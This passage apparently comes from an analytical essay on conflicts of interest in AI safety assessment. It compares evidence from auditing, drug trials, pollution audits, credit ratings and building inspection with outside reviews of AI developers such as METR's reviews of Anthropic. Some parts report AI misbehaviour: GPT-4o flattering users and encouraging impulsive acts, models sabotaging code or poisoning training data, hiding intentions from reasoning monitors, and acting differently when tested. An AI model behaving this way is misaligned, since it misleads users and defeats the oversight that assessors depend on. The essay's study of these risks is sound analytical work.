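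Some agents received a flat fee, some shared in their client's gains, and some hoped that the client would reward them with future business, but the bias did not differ significantly between these groups. With only about nine agents in each combination of role and pay, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The agents also had much less at stake than someone whose shares are worth more than their house. Still, even agents on a flat fee were biased towards their clients, although they gained nothing by it.

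The agents also underestimated how much their role had biased them. The buyers' agents thought it had lowered their estimates by $130,000 on average, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the professors'. In a third experiment, also with 112 people, 57% of agents bet that their estimate was within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% were that close. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call this process "moral seduction", in which professionals often don't notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. This is a good reason not to rely on people's own assurances that they are impartial, as the Supreme Court concluded about Justice Benjamin.

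If these results hold for AI developers, paying safety testers in cash instead of shares would help less than it seems, because a tester who has no shares but works for the head of research is still in the same position as the agent on a flat fee.

### Advisers who disclose their conflict

The easiest remedy is to disclose the conflict and let readers allow for it. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, in *The Limits of Transparency*, note that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure. A developer could state on the first page of each risk report that its writers own shares in the company.

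Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosing a conflict of interest can backfire. In their experiment, 147 students played advisers or guessers. The guessers saw jars of coins briefly from a distance and earned money for estimating the coins' value accurately. The advisers could study the jars closely before suggesting a figure.

| How the adviser earned money | Average advice | Average guess |
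|---|---|---|
| From accurate guesses | About $16 | About $14 |
| From high guesses, and the guesser didn't know | About $20 | About $17 |
| From high guesses, and the guesser knew | About $24 | About $18 |

Guessers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers felt morally free to exaggerate once they had given a warning, and that some inflated their figures because they expected guessers to discount them. Much of this exaggeration was probably deliberate, so the jar experiment is weaker evidence about honest judgment than the auditor research. It is more relevant to how people act once everyone knows about a conflict.

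Other researchers have had mixed results. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, used jars of coins again but made the advisers care about their reputations. They conclude that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that feedback, sanctions and social norms reduce the harm in some experiments, but argue that the experiments favourable to disclosure often make the adviser's lying unrealistically obvious. Misleading claims in a risk report are much harder to detect. Its readers should know about the shares, but they will probably not discount the report enough.

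### Drug trials that the manufacturer pays for

Medicine has the largest body of evidence from outside the laboratory. Cochrane's 2017 review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* combined 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Together these papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

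Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of the independent studies of a drug found that it worked, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. For harms, the reviewers had only four papers, and the result was too imprecise to support a conclusion.

The reviewers also checked whether the sponsored studies were of lower quality. They found no difference on most standard measures, such as how researchers assigned patients to groups and whether they followed them to the end of the study. Sponsored studies did better on blinding. Lisa Bero, one of the reviewers, said in the University of Sydney's *Industry funding biases drug study findings* (2017) that researchers have no validated way to detect these "subtle but systematic biases".

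Part of the gap has an innocent explanation. A company that spends its own money on a trial will tend to choose a drug it already has reason to think will work. Less innocent explanations include comparing the drug with a weak alternative and not publishing disappointing results. The pattern also isn't universal. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* lists 11 studies of the question in surgery, of which five found a link with sponsorship and six did not.

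Cochrane also found that written conclusions matched the study's own results 0.83 times as often in sponsored studies as in other studies. Promising drugs can't easily explain this, because a better drug should improve the results and the conclusions together. The mismatch suggests that some of the bias enters when people interpret their findings, much as it did with the motorcycle file.

For AI developers, the quality checks are the most worrying part, because an auditor could confirm that the testers followed every procedure and still miss bias in which tests they chose or how they summarized the results.

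### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

AI developers rarely describe how they reached a bad decision. OpenAI did so in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), about an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive acts. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

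Before the launch, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the danger of sycophancy for some time, but its launch process included no test for it. The company relied on the positive results and launched the update despite the testers' concerns. It finished the release on 25 April, began withdrawing the update three days later, and has since called the launch "the wrong call".

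Nothing in OpenAI's account points to a financial motive, and a committee with no stake in the launch might have approved it on the same evidence. But the favorable metrics measured whether people enjoyed the product, which is close to what the company earns money from. The testers' doubts also had to outweigh those metrics, so the burden of proof fell on the people urging caution, as it did at NASA.

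OpenAI corrected the mistake quickly and published an unusually frank explanation. It also promised to treat problems like this as reasons to block a launch, even when it can't measure them exactly. Users could see the flattery within hours. If the model had stayed inside the company, the testers' unease might have been the only warning.

### Commitments that gave way

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety policies, keeps a public record of changes and apparent violations. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes four cases from that record.

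| Developer | What it had committed to | What it did | Its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safeguards against misalignment for a model rated "High" for hacking ability | Released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, conceding that its measures might not appear to meet the standard | The wording was ambiguous and covered only models that can also act alone for long periods |
| Google | New tests whenever an update brings meaningful new capabilities | Released a much stronger "Deep Think" mode in February 2026 and cited tests of an older model | The older tests applied, and additional ones confirmed that the model was safe |
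| xAI | No deployment of a model that lies more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK | A week later, released a coding model that scored 71.9% | The limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding |
| Anthropic | A pause in development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds | Dropped the commitment in February 2026 | It could not bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead" |

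OpenAI, Google and xAI each had to decide whether a rule applied, and each decided that it didn't. This resembles what the students did with the motorcycle file. OpenAI's reading depended on whether the model could act alone for long periods, and the company said it had no robust way to measure that. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both thought the wording was clear.

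Anthropic's case is different because the company changed its rule openly and gave its reasons, so it may have judged its situation accurately. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable calls under that pressure. He may well be right, but the buyers' agents also thought their role had hardly affected them.

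Gallagher concludes that commitments seem to give way whenever they conflict with releasing a model. The record doesn't fully support this conclusion, because it includes only cases where a commitment gave way. Estimating how often that happens would also require cases where commitments held.

### Models that developers held back

Developers have sometimes held a model back. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then released it that November. Anthropic had a first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, but didn't offer it to the public until March 2023, and may have given up an early lead in a huge market by waiting. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI postponed the release of a model with downloadable weights to run more safety tests. Anthropic's six-week delay and the two delays that OpenAI's safety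 committee requested are further examples.

These cases are good evidence against the cynical view that developers always do what is profitable, but weaker evidence that developers' judgment is unbiased. A biased developer will still decide against its own interests when the evidence is strong enough, and, as Amodei has argued, a company may expect some reward for looking careful.

Most of these examples also concern public release. Anthropic lost revenue by delaying Claude's release in 2022, but it still used the model for its own research. OpenAI's pause of its model for very long tasks is closer to Monday's decision because the company took the model away from its own staff, though only after the model had misbehaved.

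### How to tell bias from ordinary error

A developer's honest mistakes should include both approving dangerous models and delaying harmless ones, but if the developer is biased, most would be approvals of dangerous models. The obvious test is to count how many of its known mistakes were of each kind.

That test is unfair to developers. Suppose an impartial committee makes 100 decisions, wrongly approving five models and wrongly delaying five others. The bad approvals may cause incidents that people hear about, but nobody learns that the delays were mistakes, because they have no visible effect. The public record would then contain only the five errors that favoured the company, even though the committee was unbiased.

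A better comparison would copy the panel of professors and give people with different stakes the same evidence. Two developers could each prepare a file on one of their models, with the test results and a description of the safeguards. Testers from both companies would read both files and estimate the chance of a serious incident in the first month of internal use. The answers might look like this:

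| | Company A's model | Company B's model |
|---|---|---|
| Company A's testers | 2% | 6% |
| Company B's testers | 5% | 3% |

Each group rates its own model three percentage points safer than the other group does. Both groups average 4% and both read about both models, so the gap can't come from one group being stricter in general or from one model being safer. It could still come from inside knowledge that isn't in the file, or from rivals exaggerating the dangers of each other's models. A third group with no tie to either company would help show which group was less accurate.

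If the effect were as large as it was among the auditors, and answers varied as much, the experiment would need about 115 assessors in each of two separate groups for an 80% chance of detecting it. That could be a large part of the field. Having every assessor read both files would reduce the number needed, because researchers could then compare each person's two answers. Competitors would be reluctant to exchange such files, though an outside body could remove the most sensitive details first.

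A developer could also study this question itself by recording forecasts. Before each internal deployment, everyone involved, such as the head of research, the lead tester and the trustees, would write down how many serious alerts they expect from the monitoring in the first month, before hearing anyone else's number. The company would also collect forecasts for delayed models and check them once those models are deployed. After a dozen models, it could see whether people with large shareholdings expected fewer alerts than the monitoring produced, and whether people without shares came closer.

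## Does it matter who chooses and pays the assessor?

Supporters and critics of hired auditors disagree about whether independence rules are enough while the client still hires the auditor. This can be partly tested by changing who does the hiring and seeing whether the reports change. Economists did this with factories in western India, and several other industries have changed their arrangements for their own reasons.

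### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the pollution in the factory's smoke and wastewater, and reports to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. Under the original system, the factory chose the auditor and paid for the audit.

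The auditors were already subject to independence rules. Their teams needed scientific qualifications, and the regulator recertified audit firms every two years. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certification for an inaccurate report. But factories could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, which was less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors were presumably making up their figures.

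*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the regulator. It covered all 473 eligible factories, mostly textile plants, in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly assigned 233 factories to a new audit system and left the other 240 to hire auditors as before. The new system made four changes.

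1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to do the work properly. Factories under the old system paid about 24,000 on average. The pool's money came from funds raised for the study, so the experiment didn't test a levy on the factories.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the measurements, without warning and typically about ten days later.
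4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat ones. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end, the colleges also took repeat measurements at a sample of factories under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these factories were within the legal limit for dust and soot in the smoke, but the colleges found that 59% were over it. The auditors' readings also clustered just below the limit, where a false figure is less likely to attract attention.

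| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' dust readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' dust readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Nine audit firms worked under both systems in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms reported more pollution at factories assigned to them than at factories that had hired them, though their training and professional duties were the same at both. The change therefore can't be explained by better auditors joining the new system.

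Factories also cut their pollution under the new system. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than under the old system. For one common measure of water pollution, a drop of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, at factories where the average was 191 and the legal limit was 30. A few extremely dirty factories under the old system account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

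Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator was far more likely to penalize extreme pollution. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit.

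Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits worth $7,300. The regulator adopted random assignment in 2015. But the experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the people doing the repeat measurements might eventually collude with the auditors.

### Which of the four changes worked?

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because every factory in the new system got all the changes. Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test the changes separately, and they expected them to work best together. Without repeat measurements, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent the figures. If factories chose their own auditors, a reputation for leniency would still attract customers, even with some repeat measurements.

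The evidence on two of the changes is weaker. Reported pollution under the new system had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when pay for accuracy began. The timing suggests that the bonus helped, though something else might have changed at the same time. Repeat measurements may also have helped on their own. Auditors whose work had recently been checked became more accurate at factories that still hired them directly. If that result holds up, an AI developer that insists on choosing its auditor could still make the audit more reliable by paying for surprise checks.

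The bonus seems to have worked better in Gujarat than in the laboratory, where Moore and colleagues' agents stayed biased even though they could earn extra for an accurate estimate. Many of Gujarat's auditors must have known that their figures were false, whereas the agents probably believed theirs. A bonus can give people a reason to stop lying, but they can't correct a bias they haven't noticed. An AI safety assessor who honestly gives a client the benefit of the doubt may therefore respond less to a bonus. Assigning the assessor could still help, because the assessor would no longer be working for the client.

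### Bond ratings before and after borrowers paid

A credit rating agency grades bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), the two best-known agencies, once made their money by selling ratings to investors. Moody's began charging borrowers in 1970 and S&P followed in 1974, so for about four years borrowers paid Moody's to rate the same bonds that S&P rated for investors.

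Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used Moody's ratings as a benchmark for S&P's ratings of the same bonds. When only Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds with larger expected fees or lower credit quality, where the conflict of interest was greatest.

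Higher ratings can also be more accurate. Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, argues that a contract with the issuer should give the agency more private information. He found that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults than agencies paid by investors, and he reads the higher ratings as consistent with better information. Better information could explain why ratings rose for weaker borrowers, whose prospects are harder to judge from public accounts, but it is a less natural explanation for the link with large fees.

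Studies from the years around the 2008 financial crisis are less favourable to the rating agencies. Duflo and colleagues cite Griffin and Tang, who compared two teams that judged complex bundles of debt at one agency. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-minded team that issued them, and the gap between the teams predicted later downgrades. Duflo and colleagues also cite Strobl and Xia, who compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. Their ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

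These studies suggest that hired assessors can learn more but still become too generous when a client is valuable. Frontier developers would be very valuable clients for most of the groups that could assess them.

The SEC studied the Senate's 2010 plan to have a board assign rating agencies and held a public discussion of it in 2013, but never adopted it. Critics feared that agencies with guaranteed work would compete less on quality and that investors would take an assigned rating for a government endorsement. The first objection is weak if issuers mainly reward agencies for high ratings rather than good analysis. The second would also apply to AI, because a developer could advertise a good report from an assigned assessor as official approval.

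In a milder reform, New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the rating agencies in 2008 that issuers would pay them upfront. This reduced an issuer's power to withhold payment over a disappointing rating, but issuers could still choose a different agency next time.

### Building inspectors who competed for clients

In England, the Building Act 1984 let private firms compete with local councils to inspect building work. Builders could choose between them, and the government hoped that competition would make inspection more efficient.

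In June 2017 a fire killed 72 people in Grenfell Tower, a London block of flats recently refurbished with combustible cladding. The public inquiry found that private inspectors had a commercial incentive to win and keep clients, which conflicted with their duty to the public. Competition had given council inspectors a similar conflict. Many builders and architects had come to see inspectors mainly as a source of advice.

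The inspector at Grenfell, however, worked for the council that owned the tower, so a builder's freedom to choose a private firm can't have directly caused the failed inspection. The council had its own conflict of interest, as a government would if it assessed AI models that it also buys.

The Building Safety Act 2022 ended developers' choice of who checks the riskiest buildings. According to the Building Safety Regulator, which the Act created, developers have had to apply to it since October 2023 for approval of new residential buildings over 18 metres or seven storeys, and of hospitals and care homes of the same height. For most other buildings, they can still choose between the local council and a private firm.

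The Building Control Independent Panel (2026), which the government set up after the inquiry, wants to end that choice as well. It found that competition can push fees below the cost of proper checks and encourage lighter inspections. Inspectors checked some houses only once, at completion, and missed structural defects. Private firms must hand a project back to the council when it needs formal enforcement, and the panel heard that some may delay this to protect their relationship with the client. The panel recommends that public bodies allocate the work according to competence, capacity and risk.

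In the UK government's official response, *Building Control Independent Panel report* (2026), ministers accept the panel's diagnosis but promise only further analysis of its recommendations.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat because there was no comparison group. Councils were also short of money and staff, and the government had removed some required inspection notices in 2012 and 2013, so competition is only one possible cause of poor inspections.

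Ending choice also caused problems. In 2025 many developers waited more than six months for approvals that the new regulator was supposed to give within 12 weeks, and they couldn't apply anywhere else. An AI developer might reasonably object to waiting that long for approval of a model it expects to replace within months. An assigned assessor would need enough staff to answer quickly.

### Drug companies and a regulator they can't replace

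American drug companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review their applications since Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act in 1992. The fee for a new drug with clinical data is now more than $4 million, and such fees supply about two-thirds of the money for the agency's drug reviews. But a company that dislikes the FDA's decision can't take its drug to another American regulator, so the agency doesn't lose a customer when a reviewer rejects an application.

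In return for the fees, the FDA accepted deadlines and hired more reviewers. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2002 that the typical approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from about 27 months to 14. The share of new drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons rose only slightly, from 3.1% of those approved in 1985–1992 to 3.5% in 1993–2000.

In 2014, Cassie Frank and colleagues reported a larger difference after following drugs for longer. They estimated that 27% of the drugs approved after the Act would receive a serious new warning or leave the market for safety reasons within 16 years, compared with 21% of those approved before it. The two periods differ in other ways, though, including how readily the FDA issued warnings.

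Reviewers may also hurry as a deadline approaches. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were several times as likely as others to be withdrawn later for safety reasons. FDA staff repeated the analysis with the agency's own data and found no significant difference. Carpenter's group corrected some of its data and still found a link. Even if the link is real, the cause may be that difficult drugs take up all the time available, not that reviewers hurry.

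Faster decisions also help patients. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that quicker access to new drugs under the Act saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn led to the loss of at most 56,000.

None of these studies isolates the effect of who pays, because the fees came with deadlines and extra staff. Their clearest warning is about deadlines, so a fixed start date may be a greater danger than the fee when an AI developer pays an assessor it can't replace.

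As a group, companies can still influence the FDA. The fees they pay expire every five years unless Congress renews them, and the agency negotiates its performance goals with the industry before each renewal. A common fund for AI assessors would have the same weakness if developers could bargain over its terms.

### Can anyone check the assessor of an AI model?

Gujarat's system worked in a setting where a second person could repeat the measurement and many firms could do the job. The other cases differ on both points.

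| | How an assessor's mistake can come to light | Who else could do the work |
|---|---|---|
| Pollution audits in Gujarat | A second measurement within days | Dozens of firms |
| Bond ratings | Defaults, often years later | A few large agencies |
| Inspection of tall buildings in England | Opening up finished work, or a failure | No one, by law |
| Drug approval in the United States | Further trials, or harm to patients | No one, by law |
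| Safety of a frontier model | Repeat tests for some questions, incidents for others | A few specialist groups and public institutes |

A second assessor can repeat a test on a saved version of a model because that version stays the same, whereas a factory's smoke changes from day to day. Repeating the test would expose invented scores and show whether the first assessor had tested the version to be deployed or an earlier one.

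Repeating a test is less useful when the main question is what the result means. Gujarat's auditors had a number to report and a legal limit to compare it with. Nobody has a comparable way to measure the chance that Monday's model will sabotage its work. A second assessor might use the same inadequate test and reach the same wrong conclusion. Paying assessors for agreeing with each other would encourage each to guess what the other will say.

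Duflo and colleagues mention another approach from economic theory, in which the person who hires a checker secretly changes something to see whether the checker reports it. A public body could arrange for a developer to leave a few harmless copies of a model outside its monitoring, and see whether the assessor notices. It could also give assessors a model that researchers had trained to hide a known flaw. Anthropic's researchers tried this in 2025 with a model that had a hidden objective, and three of four teams found the objective. Such tests can reveal a careless or unskilled assessor even when nobody knows the true risk of a real model. They can't show that the assessor would find the kinds of flaws that nobody has thought to plant.

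Random checks also deter less when there are few assessments. Suppose a pollution auditor falsifies reports at ten factories, each with a one-in-five chance of a repeat visit. The auditor has about an 11% chance of escaping every check (0.8^10). An AI assessor who slants two reports a year would have a 64% chance (0.8^2) at the same rate of checks. A public body would have to repeat most AI assessments to deter dishonesty equally well.

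The small number of qualified assessors also makes it harder to drop a bad one. In Gujarat, more auditors wanted work under the new system than the researchers needed, so the regulator could easily have dropped a bad auditor. If only four groups could assess frontier models, dropping one would remove a quarter of the supply. A scarce assessor may have less need to please any one client, and Duflo and colleagues agree that reputation can matter more in a concentrated market. But they say recent American experience suggests that even very concentrated markets don't keep reports reliable without oversight.

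They also suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where it takes time to learn how a client works, as it would at an AI developer.

None of this helps if a developer can decline to have an assessor at all. In Gujarat, a factory that failed to submit an audit risked losing its water and electricity, yet about 30% of the factories in the study submitted none in a given year. Some said the rule didn't apply to them, and others had closed. Random assignment made no significant difference to that share. The Monday company doesn't need an outside report before it starts the model, so it could avoid a strict assessor by not asking for a report.

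## Can outsiders learn enough without losing their independence?

If a law did require the Monday company to accept an assessor it hadn't chosen, the assessor would start out knowing very little. A pollution auditor in Gujarat could put a probe in the chimney, but the evidence about a frontier model is spread across training logs, test results, internal messages and the memories of the people who ran the tests. An outsider who reads only the finished assessment learns what its writers chose to include, and might never find out that most of the results come from a three-week-old version of the model.

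An outsider with a desk near the testers would probably hear about that on Friday. But they would also eat lunch with the testers, need their help to understand the company's systems, and stay only as long as the company allowed. The nonprofit evaluator METR has tried both arrangements at Anthropic since August 2025, first reading documents from outside and later working in the company's offices.

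### Reading a risk report from outside

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models. The report covered unrequested actions that could contribute to a later catastrophe, such as planting weaknesses in code or poisoning the data used to train future models. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low and asked METR to check its reasoning.

According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave the reviewers the unredacted report, a critical review by one of its own teams, samples of data from earlier tests, and written or spoken answers to their questions. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that its judgment would depend on, for instance that nobody had trained the model to conceal a dangerous ability.

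One answer on the checklist turned out to be doubtful. Models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors can read it for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out of its reasoning but still have them. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the written reasoning. METR knew what to ask and requested details, which led Anthropic to look more closely. The company found that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised parts of its report. Nothing suggests that the first answer was dishonest, but Anthropic hadn't checked carefully enough before giving it.

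METR had more trouble checking the other answers. It asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's responses, but by the time it published, it had interviewed only one, whose account was broadly consistent with the checklist. METR also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into the models.

The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. They still had three significant objections to the argument:

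- Anthropic claimed that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought the model might act on a bad goal almost by instinct, without ever writing it down.
- The model might recognise tests of its behaviour and act differently in them, which would make good results less reassuring than Anthropic supposed.
- Anthropic didn't explain how it had judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage, such as interfering with safety research.

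None of these changed METR's conclusion, partly because Opus 4 was not very capable. The final version of the review listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, down from six and 17 in an earlier draft. Anthropic had fixed some of the problems in its report and answered others privately, so readers can't judge all the answers that satisfied the reviewers.

METR has also been willing to reject a developer's argument. In May 2026, it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and said that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). The reviewers thought the staff survey at the centre of the case provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

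### A desk inside the company

All of these reviews began with a document Anthropic had written, and a reviewer can easily miss a subject that the document leaves out. In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that every frontier developer give embedded evaluators ongoing "employee-like" access. The evaluators would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei committed Anthropic to doing this without waiting for competitors.

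On 15 October Anthropic announced that the work with METR had started. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR staff had moved into the company's offices, and Anthropic supplied their workspace and equipment. METR publishes its results, but Anthropic can redact information that isn't already public.

Anthropic explained that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. The evaluators are supposed to read that material on the public's behalf and report their conclusions. The company also wrote that evaluators should not depend on it financially or operationally. But anyone who works in Anthropic's offices on its equipment depends on it operationally to some extent, which seems hard for an insider to avoid.

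In return, METR obtained the right to disclose whether Anthropic has redacted anything and whether METR's findings depend significantly on the redacted material. Without that right, readers couldn't tell whether a report lacked detail because the evidence was weak or because Anthropic had redacted much of it.

### How fast is Anthropic's research speeding up?

METR used its new access to study how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, or about half a year of one person's time in total. METR held around 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

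Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. They compared how fast the score had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Recent progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models | 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
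| The same, with other reasonable choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About twice as fast, though 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising |

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but stressed how uncertain this was. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work. Lorica also notes that METR's "employee-like" access did not include unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

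The evaluators could compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In August the company had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of the same report, which gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also called it "plausible" that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's public sentence was defensible, but it left out how close the estimate was to two, which a reviewer with only the public report couldn't have known.

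METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also dated 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic disclosed in its share-sale filing that it considered its threshold for automated research met, though the timing doesn't prove that METR changed anyone's mind.

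### The evidence readers couldn't see

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that the evaluators could freely share their broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could speed up other AI developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

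Anthropic's reason for the redactions is believable. A detailed account of why its research had become faster would help competitors speed up their own, which would work against the purpose of a safety review. But the same details could also embarrass the company or be evidence that it should slow down. Only Anthropic and METR know which of the redacted details would have any of these effects.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) regrets the redactions, which included the analysis of possible bottlenecks, but accepts them as necessary to have a report at all. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Mowshowitz thinks the assessment implies that METR had a stronger case than it could publish, and that Congress should subpoena the full version.

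METR also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust its judgment as well as its honesty. In September, six weeks before the assessment appeared, Cotra (2026) had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that readers should be able, as far as possible, to form their own view of the difficult scientific questions. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, added that readers will still generally have to trust that evaluators aren't lying. Published evidence also lets other scientists judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring friendly ones.

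Very little had previously been redacted from METR's reviews of Anthropic. In March, METR (2026) examined five redactions in Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, and found that publishing the removed passages would have had some downside for Anthropic and added little to the public's understanding. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic removed nothing from their small October review, although it could have vetoed publication. The reviewers made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

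| METR's review | Evidence | Anthropic's power over the text | What Anthropic removed from the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage risk, October 2025 | Unredacted report, supporting documents, answers to questions | Review before publication | Nothing |
| Misalignment, 20 October 2026 | The internal risk report only | Veto and redaction | Nothing |
| Research acceleration, 5 November 2026 | Extensive internal data and about 15 interviews, over 11 weeks | Redaction of non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

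In these three cases, Anthropic redacted heavily only when METR had seen the most. Three reviews on different subjects can't establish a rule, but the pattern is unsurprising because a company has little reason to censor a review based on material it has already prepared for outsiders. With closer access, Anthropic seems to select less of the evidence before METR sees it and more of it afterward, before the public does. That is an improvement, because at least one outsider has read the withheld material and can object.

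### Would METR pass an accountant's test?

After Amodei named METR as a possible embedded evaluator, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not a meaningful check. Part of the argument rests on METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges writes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally count as conflicted, and that METR would probably have to step aside under the same standard.

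Gyges also thinks METR is far too small. It has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands of people. And Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time, so evaluators who "don't play nice" risk losing access.

Money is the most disputed part. METR is funded by donations, has never accepted funding from AI companies, and refuses donations made by or at the direction of frontier developers' employees. But it uses large amounts of free tokens, the units in which developers sell the use of their models, and Gyges points out that these are worth millions of dollars. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's recent funding, which came through a programme at the research organisation RAND, back to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects everyone understood where the money would end up, but concedes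 there is no proof.

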